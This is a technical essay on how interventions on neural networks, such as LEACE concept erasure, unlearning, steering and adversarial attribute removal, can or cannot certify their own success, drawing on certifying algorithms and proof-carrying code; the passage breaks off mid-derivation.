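# When an intervention on a neural network can certify its own success

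## Certifying algorithms, proof-carrying code and what interventions claim

An intervention is any deliberate change to a trained neural network's weights or to the internal values it computes. Researchers intervene to remove information about gender, replace an outdated fact, make a model forget a copyrighted book, or find out what a component does by switching it off. The software that makes the change usually prints a score at the end, such as a drop in accuracy on the unwanted skill from 94 per cent to 51. This score is a self-report, a measure of success that the tool computes with its own data, objective or classifier.

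The programmer of a tool that edits a neural network has some reason to believe the tool's report of success, but someone who downloads the edited network has very little. A bug may have corrupted both the edit and the score, the test data may have been too easy, or "success" may have meant something narrower than the user assumes. Computer scientists have long had the same problem with ordinary programs, and one of their solutions doesn't require trusting the program.

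### Answers that come with evidence

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user cannot tell whether y is right. A certifying algorithm also returns a third item, w, which *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls a certificate or witness. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects. The method depends on the witness property, which is that if the checker accepts, then y is a correct output for x. In symbols, W(x, y, w) ⟹ ψ(x, y), where W is the checker's test and ψ is the specification, the exact statement of what counts as correct. A check with this property is sound, which means it never accepts a false claim.

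Euclid's algorithm returns 3 as the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15, but that output alone doesn't show that no larger number divides both. The extended version of the algorithm also returns a witness, the integers 3 and −2, for which 3·15 − 2·21 = 3. The checker confirms that 3 divides both 21 and 15, and that 45 − 42 = 3. This proves the answer correct, because any common divisor of 15 and 21 must also divide 3·15 − 2·21, which is 3, and so can't be larger than 3. If a bug had produced 5, the checker would have found that 5 doesn't divide 21. A wrong answer of 1 would have failed with any witness, because every sum of multiples of 21 and 15 is a multiple of 3.

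Some yes-or-no questions need a different kind of witness for each answer. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and it is bipartite if the points can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins a red point to a blue one. The witness for a yes is the colouring, which the checker verifies by going through the edges. The witness for a no is a cycle with an odd number of edges. Around a cycle of five points, for example, the colours would have to run red, blue, red, blue, red, but the first and last points are joined and both are red. An algorithm can find one witness or the other with almost no extra computation. It colours outwards from a starting point and records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If an edge joins two points of the same colour, that edge and the two trails back to the start form a loop of odd length.

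The user of this program only needs to know that a graph with an odd cycle has no two-colouring, which is the easy half of the theorem. The programmer relies on the converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, because it guarantees that the program will always have an odd cycle to output when no two-colouring exists.

McConnell and colleagues also require, in deliberately informal terms, that the check be trivial to carry out and that the witness property have a simple proof. Together these requirements exclude two shortcuts. In the first, a program hands over a complete log of its own run. Anyone can replay the log, but it leads to a right answer only if the program was correct, which is what is in doubt. In the second, the checker solves the original problem again, which saves no work. The log is still relevant to neural networks, where a record that lets others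 rerun a measurement is often the best evidence available. Such a record can establish that the measurement came out as stated, but not that it was the right thing to measure.

The notion is old, but its use as a rule for building software goes back to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher developed. In 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test, a program that decides whether a given graph can be drawn without crossing edges. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) recount in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* that in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classed as non-planar, together with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. The algorithm was correct, but its implementation had a bug that took some days to find. The drawing was a witness that the graph was planar, but LEDA had given no evidence for its own answer.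 They then made the program justify negative answers as well, by pointing to one of two small patterns inside the graph that cannot be drawn without a crossing. In *Certifying Algorithms*, a talk that shares its title with the survey, Mehlhorn says that the idea became a design principle for the whole library in 1995.

Checkers are short, but they can still be wrong. LEDA's program for finding maximum matchings (the largest sets of edges in which no two share an endpoint) has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Alkassar and colleagues point out that the published matching checker never tested whether the edges formed a matching, though for years Mehlhorn had answered the question of who checks the checker by saying that checkers are too simple to get wrong. McConnell and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with sorting, where a checker must confirm that the output is in order and also that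 it contains the same elements as the input, because an empty list would pass the first test.

The same mistake is easy to make with interventions on networks. Setting every weight to zero removes the target skill, but it removes the network's other skills too. A removal claim, that a target skill is gone, is therefore worth little without a preservation claim, that another skill still works.

### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

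Someone computing a common divisor only has to worry about bugs, but someone running a stranger's program in the kernel, the core of an operating system, also has to worry about malice. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code for this situation in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, and Necula gave the technical details a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

The consumer of the code first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a foreign program may perform, the conditions under which it may perform them, and what must hold when it starts and finishes. An untrusted producer writes a program and compiles it to machine code. A mechanical procedure turns the code and the policy into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula by any means available and attaches the proof to the code. The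 consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks that the attached proof proves it, and then runs the program without supervision.

Recomputing the formula ties the proof to the code. Tampering with either usually makes the check fail, and Necula observes that in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside the kernel. Each proof needed validating only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters built with the rival safety techniques of the time. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs, which the design leaves to the code's producer.

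The consumer still has to trust what is usually called the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate's claim to be true. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make this base as small as possible for a real application, and theirs came to 2,668 lines of code. Java virtual machines, which also have to keep downloaded code harmless, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines, and early browsers that ran Java had averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. Appel and colleagues concede that lines of code are a crude measure, but at that rate one would expect about one such bug in their trusted base and between 17 and 67 in a virtual machine's.

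Of those 2,668 lines, only 803 are the checking program. The remaining 1,865 are specification: axioms of logic and arithmetic, a description of the Sparc processor's instructions and their effects, and 105 lines that define "safe". All of this has to be trusted, since, in their words, "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." Such a specification can be written for a processor because the manufacturer documents what each instruction does, but no comparable manual defines what it means for a language model to have forgotten a person. McConnell and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem in LEDA, where designing checkers revealed assumptions that the specifications had left unstated, such as one routine's assumption that the graph had no isolated points.

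The size of the trusted base is under debate in the Linux kernel, which admits small extension programs after a built-in verifier has analysed them. Sun and Su object in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that this puts the entire verifier in the trusted base, although it is complicated, frequently revised, and has had bugs that led to security problems. A proposed kernel change, *PATCH RFC 00/17 bpf*, would use solvers of more than 500,000 lines for the hard reasoning and check the resulting proofs inside the kernel with a checker of about 5,000 lines. The 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference programme included a talk on a certificate language for such extensions.

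### Networks and the ways of changing them

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) defines each neuron as applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of values from the preceding layer. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the values that the neurons produce, and they vary with the input. A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Success on fresh examples shows that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can use, but failure is much less informative.

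Concept erasure changes a model's activations, or the weights that produce them, so that a property such as gender can no longer be read from the activations. In image generators, it aims to stop the model from drawing certain things, such as pictures in a particular artist's style. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or another fixed value, usually to learn what the component did. A fact edit changes a limited set of weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question such as who runs a company. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its output towards or away from some trait. Unlearning tries to undo the influence of particular training data. The natural comparison is with a retrained reference, a model trained in the same way without that data.

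After any of these interventions, an attacker may try to recover what the intervention removed. The attacker may be a hostile user or a careful colleague, and may use a new probe, a search for prompts, or further training (fine-tuning).

### What a success claim is about

"It worked" can mean several different things, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

The weakest claim is about a finite dataset, for example that the edited model gives the new answer on 1,940 of these 2,000 prompts. Anyone with the weights, the prompts and the scoring rule can check this by running the model, without any further witness. The prompts are still part of the trusted base. If the tool used the same prompts to make the edit, the count can be accurate and still mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of what the model now believes.

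Often the claim is about an average over the questions that users will ask. A finite sample can support such a claim only with some stated confidence. If a model fails on one question in a hundred, the chance that it passes 300 independent random questions is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent, so 300 clean answers are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A small chance of error need not disqualify a check. McConnell and colleagues include randomized checkers, such as a test for whether the product of two tables of bits, A and B, equals a third, C. The checker multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. A false claim passes each round with probability at most one half, so it passes twenty rounds with probability less than one in a million. This bound holds whatever tables a cheat supplies, because the checker chooses the random vectors.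 The bound from a sample of questions, however, holds only for the distribution from which the questions came, and an attacker does not draw prompts from that distribution.

Claims about every input remove this loophole. An example is the claim that no image within a certain distance of a given one, or no prompt of up to fifty words, brings the skill back. Testing a sample of inputs can refute such a claim, but can establish it only if the sample covers every case.

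Another kind of claim is that no probe, however designed and trained, can recover the concept from the activations. Such a claim ranges over functions instead of inputs, and the set of possible functions is vast. If a tool trains one probe and it performs at chance, this shows only that this particular probe failed, perhaps because it was trained too briefly.

A claim about how a model was produced needs evidence from the procedure that produced it. For example, a hospital may want to know that a model was produced without using a certain patient's record. In principle, training with the record and training without it can produce exactly the same weights, in which case no test of the weights alone could tell which run took place.

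### Showing a failure and showing that there is none

Suppose a company claims that no prompt will recover a fact it has erased from a model. If the claim is false, some prompt recovers the fact, and whoever finds that prompt can publish it for others to check with a single run of the model. If the claim is true, the company has no comparable prompt to publish. A long list of prompts that failed to recover the fact doesn't show that every prompt will fail. McConnell and colleagues repeat the standard objection to software testing, that tests can prove the presence of errors but never their absence.

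The boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how much the certificates for a possible and an impossible case can differ in size. The problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two classes so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is possible for n up to 7,824 but impossible for 7,825, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of each number's class, which fits in less than a kilobyte. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved the impossible case in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, with a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild the proof.

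A formally verified checker has since confirmed the result. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), solving the problem's million cases again took 508 days of processor time and checking them took 2,608, so a sound check can take longer than the solving. The result still depends on the logical formula correctly encoding the question about numbers, so the specification remains in the trusted base however good the checker is.

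For neural networks, the corresponding question is called reachability. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) defines it as whether some input that meets one condition leads the network to an output that meets another. If the output condition describes a failure, a yes refutes the claim of success. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes has a short witness that a checker can verify quickly.

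*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off as the short witness, because a failing input made of real numbers might need infinitely many digits to write down. With that list fixed, every unit either passes its value through or returns zero, so the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input or establish that the list allows none. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends this reasoning to networks that run repeatedly on their own output, and uses it to obtain a failing input made of fractions of manageable length.

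Proving a no requires ruling out every such list of on and off units. Suppose a network with one unit computes max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1. If the unit is off, the output is 0. If it is on, the output is x − 1, which is at most 1. These two cases complete the proof. Twenty units give up to about a million cases, and a hundred units up to about 10³⁰. Clever methods can discard many cases at once, but no known method always produces a short proof. McConnell and colleagues show why such a method would be surprising. A question with short, quickly checkable witnesses for both answers lies in both NP and coNP, the class in which every no has such a witness. If even one NP-complete question had witnesses for both answers, the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are, but the question is still open.

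These statements concern the worst case, and they do not rule out a short proof for a particular network or a particular kind of claim. An odd cycle, for example, is a short witness that a graph has no two-colouring, and a theorem guarantees that every such graph contains one. McConnell and colleagues also cite a tour of 85,900 cities that other researchers certified as optimal, although the general problem is NP-complete. Certifying it took a great deal of ingenuity on that single instance.

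Success claims for interventions divide in the same way. Rerunning the network settles whether an edit had a stated effect on stated inputs. A claim that nothing of the old skill or concept remains can be settled this directly only if someone has found a short witness of absence. Such a witness exists for linear readers of the activations, and one matrix product checks it. Some network verifiers also output a proof with their verdict. For most other removal claims, the evidence is that attackers searched and found nothing, and its strength depends on how hard they looked.

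## Linear concept erasure, where one matrix product checks the claim

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method for erasing labelled properties, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. After the erasure, no linear reader can predict the label better than a constant guess. The method provides a short witness of this absence, which a user can check on the data at hand. Of all interventions on networks, LEACE is the closest to a certifying algorithm.

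A linear reader multiplies each coordinate of an activation vector x by a weight and adds the results to a constant. With several classes, it produces one score per class, b + Mx, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. A loss function measures how bad the scores are for a given true label. The loss is convex if its value at the average of two sets of scores never exceeds the average of its values at those two sets. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex. Activations linearly guard a label if, under every convex loss, no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best reader that gives the same scores for every x.

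### Equal averages defeat every linear reader

This definition ranges over infinitely many readers and losses, so nobody can test it directly. *LEACE* proves it equivalent to two conditions that anyone can test. One is that every class has the same mean activation vector. The other is that every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with every label. If zⱼ is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everything else, then

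Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(class j) × (mean of xᵢ in class j − overall mean of xᵢ).

Every class has a positive probability, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means agree.

The proof that equal class means guard the label uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For any linear reader and any convex loss, the average loss on class j is therefore at least the loss at the reader's average score on that class. Because the reader is linear, this average score is b + Mμⱼ, where μⱼ is the mean activation of the class. If all the classes have the same mean μ, the average score is b + Mμ for every class. A reader that ignores the activations and always outputs b + Mμ therefore does at least as well as the original reader.

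*LEACE* proves the converse using cross-entropy. At the best constant guess, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the differences between the class means, so if the means differ, some small change in the weights lowers the loss. As with odd cycles in graphs, the easy half of the theorem is enough to make the check sound. The converse guarantees that the check never rejects an erasure that guards the label.

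### The eraser and its check

Let Σ be the table of these covariances, with one row per coordinate and one column per class. An eraser of the form x ↦ Px + b turns this table into PΣ, because covariance is linear and adding a constant doesn't affect it. The erased activations therefore guard the label if and only if PΣ = 0.

Many matrices P satisfy this condition. LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

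r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions. Q is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of WΣ, the directions that correlate with the label after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of x that correlates with the label, so P = I − W⁺QW.

Suppose class A consists of the points (2, 1) and (2, −1), and class B of (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B. The overall mean is (0, 0), so the covariance of the first coordinate with z is the average of x₁z, which is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. For the second coordinate it is (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0. This makes Σ the column (1, 0), and a second column for class B would only repeat it with the opposite sign. The coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and don't correlate with each other, so whitening halves the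 first and leaves the second alone. Q then keeps only the first coordinate, W⁺ doubles it again, and the subtraction removes it from x. The eraser is

P = [0 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The checker computes PΣ = (0·1 + 0·0, 0·1 + 1·0) = (0, 0) and accepts. Both classes now consist of the points (0, 1) and (0, −1).

If a bug had left 0.1 in the top left corner of P, the product would have been (0.1, 0) and the checker would have rejected it. The first coordinate would have been 0.2 for class A and −0.2 for class B, so a linear reader with a weight ten times as large would have recovered the original scores. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that the same recovery is possible for soft filters in general, which shrink some directions without deleting any. Such a filter is invertible, so a newly fitted linear reader can compensate for it exactly.

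For the same reason, a checker must account for rounding. Computer arithmetic rarely produces an exact zero, but a checker that treated every entry below a millionth as zero would be unsound, because it would pass a filter that shrank the first coordinate to a billionth of its size. The checker should either calculate with exact fractions or compare any remaining difference between the means with the remaining spread in the same direction.

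The check requires the activations, the labels and P. With 100,000 examples of 768 coordinates each and two classes, computing Σ takes about 77 million multiplications, and computing PΣ takes about 600,000 more. Fitting the eraser takes roughly 59 billion, mostly to compute the coordinates' covariance. Earlier methods, such as spectral attribute removal (SAL), also pass the check with suitable settings. Their inventors had not proved that these methods guard the label, but the check doesn't require such a proof because it depends only on PΣ.

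Trusting the certificate requires trusting the labels and the recording of the activations. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from language models, the labels came from an automatic tagger, so the certified claim was about the tagger's output, including its mistakes.

### What the check leaves out about preservation

The zero matrix also passes, since it sends every activation to the same point, and sometimes it is the only matrix that does. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case in which the concept to erase is an expert's four-number summary. The activations contain four independent factors, whose correlations with their counterparts in the summary are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Since every factor has some covariance with the summary, PΣ = 0 forces P to be zero. Exact erasure therefore also discards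 the two weakly correlated factors, which were the ones worth keeping.

Some matrices that pass the first check change the activations more than others. *LEACE* gives an example with four equally likely points. The first coordinate and the label z are independent, each 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum, so Σ = (0, 1). The obvious eraser deletes the second coordinate, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. The LEACE eraser replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which moves them by 1. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, an eraser P that passes the first check has the smallest possible mean squared distance whenever some matrix Λ satisfies (P − I)C = ΛΣᵀ. In this example, Λ = (0, −1) works for the LEACE eraser, and no Λ works for the obvious one.

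An edit that moves activations only slightly on average can still destroy information that another task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a second condition. Its method, SPLINCE, requires both PΣ = 0 and PT = T, where T holds the covariances of the activations with a task label. Computing the product PT checks whether those covariances are preserved. Suppose the task in the four-point example is to predict the second coordinate, so that T = (1, 2). LEACE changes T to (1, 1), while SPLINCE replaces the second coordinate with twice the first, which keeps T at (1, 2).

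The benefit disappears if someone trains a new linear classifier on the result. The obvious eraser, LEACE and SPLINCE all produce points that depend only on the first coordinate, so a retrained linear classifier can make the same predictions from each. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE lead to the same predictions in general, provided the new classifier is trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights). SPLINCE can therefore help when the existing classifier must be kept.

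Preserving one feature exactly can also require large weights. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have cosine ρ. Any linear map that deletes one and leaves the other intact must amplify some direction by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. Applying LEACE at many layers of a network caused a related problem in some models, where the activations grew until the computation failed. Mixing P with a perpendicular projection that also satisfied the condition solved this. The guarantee still held because any weighted average of two matrices that pass the check also passes.

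Steering is closely related to LEACE. A steering vector s is usually the difference between the average activations with and without some trait. Adding s to every activation moves both averages equally, so Σ doesn't change and linear readers lose no information about the trait. Another common form of steering removes the trait by projection, replacing an activation h with h − (h·s)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that this projection is a special case of LEACE for activations with mean zero and equal variance in all directions.

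Real activations seldom meet these conditions, but only minimality requires them. With two classes, Σ is a multiple of s, so projection satisfies PΣ = 0 for any activations as long as s has length 1. In the first example, s is (4, 0). Using it without rescaling would multiply the first coordinate by 1 − 16 = −15. This would leave the classes fifteen times as far apart, and the checker would reject the result.

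### Readers outside the guarantee

Suppose one class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so Σ is zero and LEACE leaves the points unchanged. The data pass the check, but a nonlinear classifier can still separate the classes. The product of the coordinates is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Two ReLU units can also compute |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 in the first class and 0 in the second.

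Real embeddings (the activation vectors a network produces to summarize its input) leak erased information in a similar way. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as blond hair or eyeglasses from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. Small neural networks that they trained on the erased embeddings still detected the attributes in new images, with average AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Nonlinear erasers aim to prevent this, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes existing ones as stronger in practice but weaker in their guarantees.

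Even a linear classifier can sometimes predict the concept more accurately than a constant guess, because the guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Suppose a single coordinate in class A is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise, and class B is its mirror image, −3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise. Both means are zero, yet the rule "negative means A" is right 75 per cent of the time, and a constant guess only 50. The guarantee still holds for convex losses, because the rule's mistakes, though rarer, lie three times as far from zero as its successes and cancel the gain from them. Replacing 3 with 99 and 1/4 with 1/100 keeps the means at zero and raises the accuracy to 99 per cent. Linear guardedness therefore puts no limit below 100 per cent on the accuracy of a linear score with a threshold, although the abstract of *LEACE* states that the method prevents "all linear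 classifiers from detecting a concept".

Ordinary training would not find this rule, because it minimizes a convex loss and would converge to a weight of zero. An attacker who searches for thresholds directly could find it.

Equal means also don't guarantee equal decisions. *LEACE* tested how erasing gender from biography embeddings produced by BERT, a language model, affected the prediction of professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted to the erased embeddings.

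### The guarantee on fresh data

The covariances are exactly zero only on the data used to compute Σ. On this data, a fully trained linear probe with the usual loss must return a constant score, so its AUROC must be exactly 0.5. He and colleagues found 0.5 in every run, as the theorem requires. A score of 0.5 on this data is therefore evidence only that the tool's arithmetic worked. On new images, linear attackers reached average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554.

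A rough calculation by He and colleagues explains an excess of about this size. Suppose the eraser's training data has n examples of d coordinates each, and a fraction p of them has the attribute. The eraser deletes the estimated difference between the class means, so any error in the estimate remains. After whitening, the remaining squared distance between the true means is about (d − 1)/(n·p(1 − p)), provided the original difference was large compared with the error. With 768 coordinates and 100,000 examples, half of them with the attribute, this is 767/25,000, or about 0.03. The means are then 0.18 standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier using exactly the right direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.55. With only 1,000 examples, the distance would be 1.75 standard deviations and the AUROC about 0.89. He and colleagues treat these values as rough upper reference points, because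 an attacker also has to estimate the direction.

Claims about new data therefore need a test on new data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* used separate sets of examples to fit the eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. It concludes only that LEACE reduced what linear probes could recover from unseen examples, which doesn't show that the information was gone.

### Scrubbing every layer

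The next layer in a deep network can extract information nonlinearly. If it receives the four points whose class is determined by the product x₁x₂, its ReLU units can compute |x₁ + x₂|, from which later layers can decode the class linearly.

*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser on the activations at the first layer, applies it, runs the changed activations through that layer, fits a new eraser on the output, and continues to the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes later activations, so erasers fitted separately on the original network would be based on the wrong covariances. A checker can verify each layer's product PΣ, but it has to run the scrubbed network to obtain each Σ. The certificate covers only the points where the erasers act, not the nonlinear steps between them.

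Researchers use scrubbing mainly to find out what a model relies on. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), for instance, removed information about sentence structure and compared the models' performance on translation and semantic parsing before and after. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the LLaMA and Pythia families of language models and measured how well they then predicted text. The results below are in bits per byte, and higher numbers mean worse prediction. SAL passes the same algebraic check as LEACE but ignores correlations between coordinates.

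| Model | No change | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the models seem to depend specifically on the directions erased to remove parts of speech. *LEACE* attributes SAL's higher numbers to damage to other useful features, and concludes that SAL alone would have overstated the importance of parts of speech. The same reasoning applies to the LEACE method, because after scrubbing, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a rule that uses only how common each token (a word or piece of a word) is. Losing parts of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so LEACE probably removed or distorted something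 else.

Other experiments have tested more directly whether an erasure affects only its target. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts, including negation, at each of BERT's 12 layers, and 8 of its 11 checks of specificity passed. In one of the failed checks, erasing negation slightly improved average performance across the deeper layers on a test that should have required negation, although the same erasure at layer 6 cut accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent. Such measurements can also contain ordinary mistakes that a certificate would exclude. An early version of *LEACE* reported that BERT predicted missing words better after losing a random part of its activations, because someone had typed 0.892 instead of 0.928 for the unmodified model.

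### Leakage within a diagnosis

A hospital might want to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), without revealing which patients have a chest tube, which is evidence of past treatment. A study by He and colleagues examined this case with 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

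They prove that in such a situation linear guardedness conflicts with the purpose of sharing. For example, a linear score might average 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. It would then average 0.88 over the images with a tube and 0.11 over those without, but linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. To meet this requirement, the score must either stop depending on the diagnosis, which makes it useless, or differ on average between images with and without a tube that share the same diagnosis. In the second case, the score reveals information about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis, which He and colleagues call conditional leakage. SPLINCE also has this leakage because it preserves the linear signal about the task.

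Two routine audits did not detect the leak. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it had to. Without the diagnosis, the best attack reached an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing. But when He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the AUROC was 0.771, or 0.606 for a linear attacker. Estimation error explained part of the linear attacker's advantage over chance, but when they fitted the eraser on the released embeddings, linear attackers still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. The AUROC of a linear detector for pneumothorax had also dropped, from 0.907 to 0.731.

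Their alternative, TC-LEACE, uses the same mathematics with a different specification. It computes the covariance between the embedding and the tube label separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, puts the two results into Σ as columns, and again requires PΣ = 0. The check takes about as much computation as before, but it now certifies that, within each diagnosis, the mean embedding is the same with and without a tube. The tube remains predictable to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it. The linear detector recovered to 0.865. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related, the improvement over LEACE did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had fixed in advance.

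Neither eraser stopped nonlinear attacks on the X-rays. When the diagnosis was known, the best attacker reached an AUROC of 0.767 after TC-LEACE and 0.771 after LEACE.

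## Erasure judged by the classifier it was trained to defeat

LEACE comes with a proof that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept. Many other erasure methods rely instead on an experiment in which a classifier trained to find the concept in the activations does no better than chance. The value of this result depends on how the classifier was trained. In adversarial removal, the classifier is part of the method, and training adjusts the rest of the network to make it fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed that such a classifier can perform at chance while a new one, built in the same way, still finds the concept.

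### Gradient reversal

Elazar and Goldberg wanted networks that classify tweets without relying on the author's race, gender or age. Their network has an encoder that turns a tweet into a vector h and a task classifier that predicts something harmless from h, such as whether the tweet is positive. An adversary predicts the protected attribute from the same h.

In each training step, the encoder computes h and both classifiers make their predictions. Comparing these with the true labels gives two losses. The training software then works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each value would change a loss. It uses them to adjust each classifier's weights to lower that classifier's own loss, and the encoder's weights to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's.

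A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary produces this last effect. It leaves h unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, where λ sets the strength of the reversal. If raising one coordinate of h would increase the adversary's loss, the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to raise that coordinate, whereas ordinary training would push it to lower it. The adversary's weights come after the layer, so they receive the ordinary gradient and keep improving.

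Even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance and stays there, h may still contain the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg mention a contemporary study of private text representations that reported only the adversary's accuracy.

### A new attacker on the same tweets

Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that guessing would be right half the time. For race they used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 evaluation tweets, with labels that another program had inferred from users' locations and words. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0 per cent. The standard error for guessing on 10,000 balanced examples is half a percentage point, so this is about twelve standard errors above chance. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial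 training, the attacker reached 59.7 per cent.

The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. In every row below, the adversary itself scored about 50 per cent.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training (%) | Attacker, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
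| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Overfitting does not explain the gap. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90 per cent of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the rest, and the attackers still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent. The attribute could therefore be recovered even from tweets the encoder was trained on.

Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. With sentiment as the task and race as the protected attribute, larger adversaries of up to 8,000 hidden units did no better than the original, which had 300. For gender, an adversary with 8,000 units reduced the attacker's accuracy to 55.4 per cent. For age, 500 units reduced it to 54.3 per cent, but 5,000 left it at 60.2, higher than with no adversary. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, although using two had raised it to 57.4. With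 ten, the network could no longer learn the sentiment task.

### What the adversary's failure is evidence of

A small game shows how an adversary can be right only half the time while the attribute stays fully readable. Let z be 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The encoder outputs az, and the adversary multiplies this by w and guesses the group from the sign. It is right about everyone when wa is positive and wrong about everyone when wa is negative. Under the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−wa)), small training steps with λ = 1 follow

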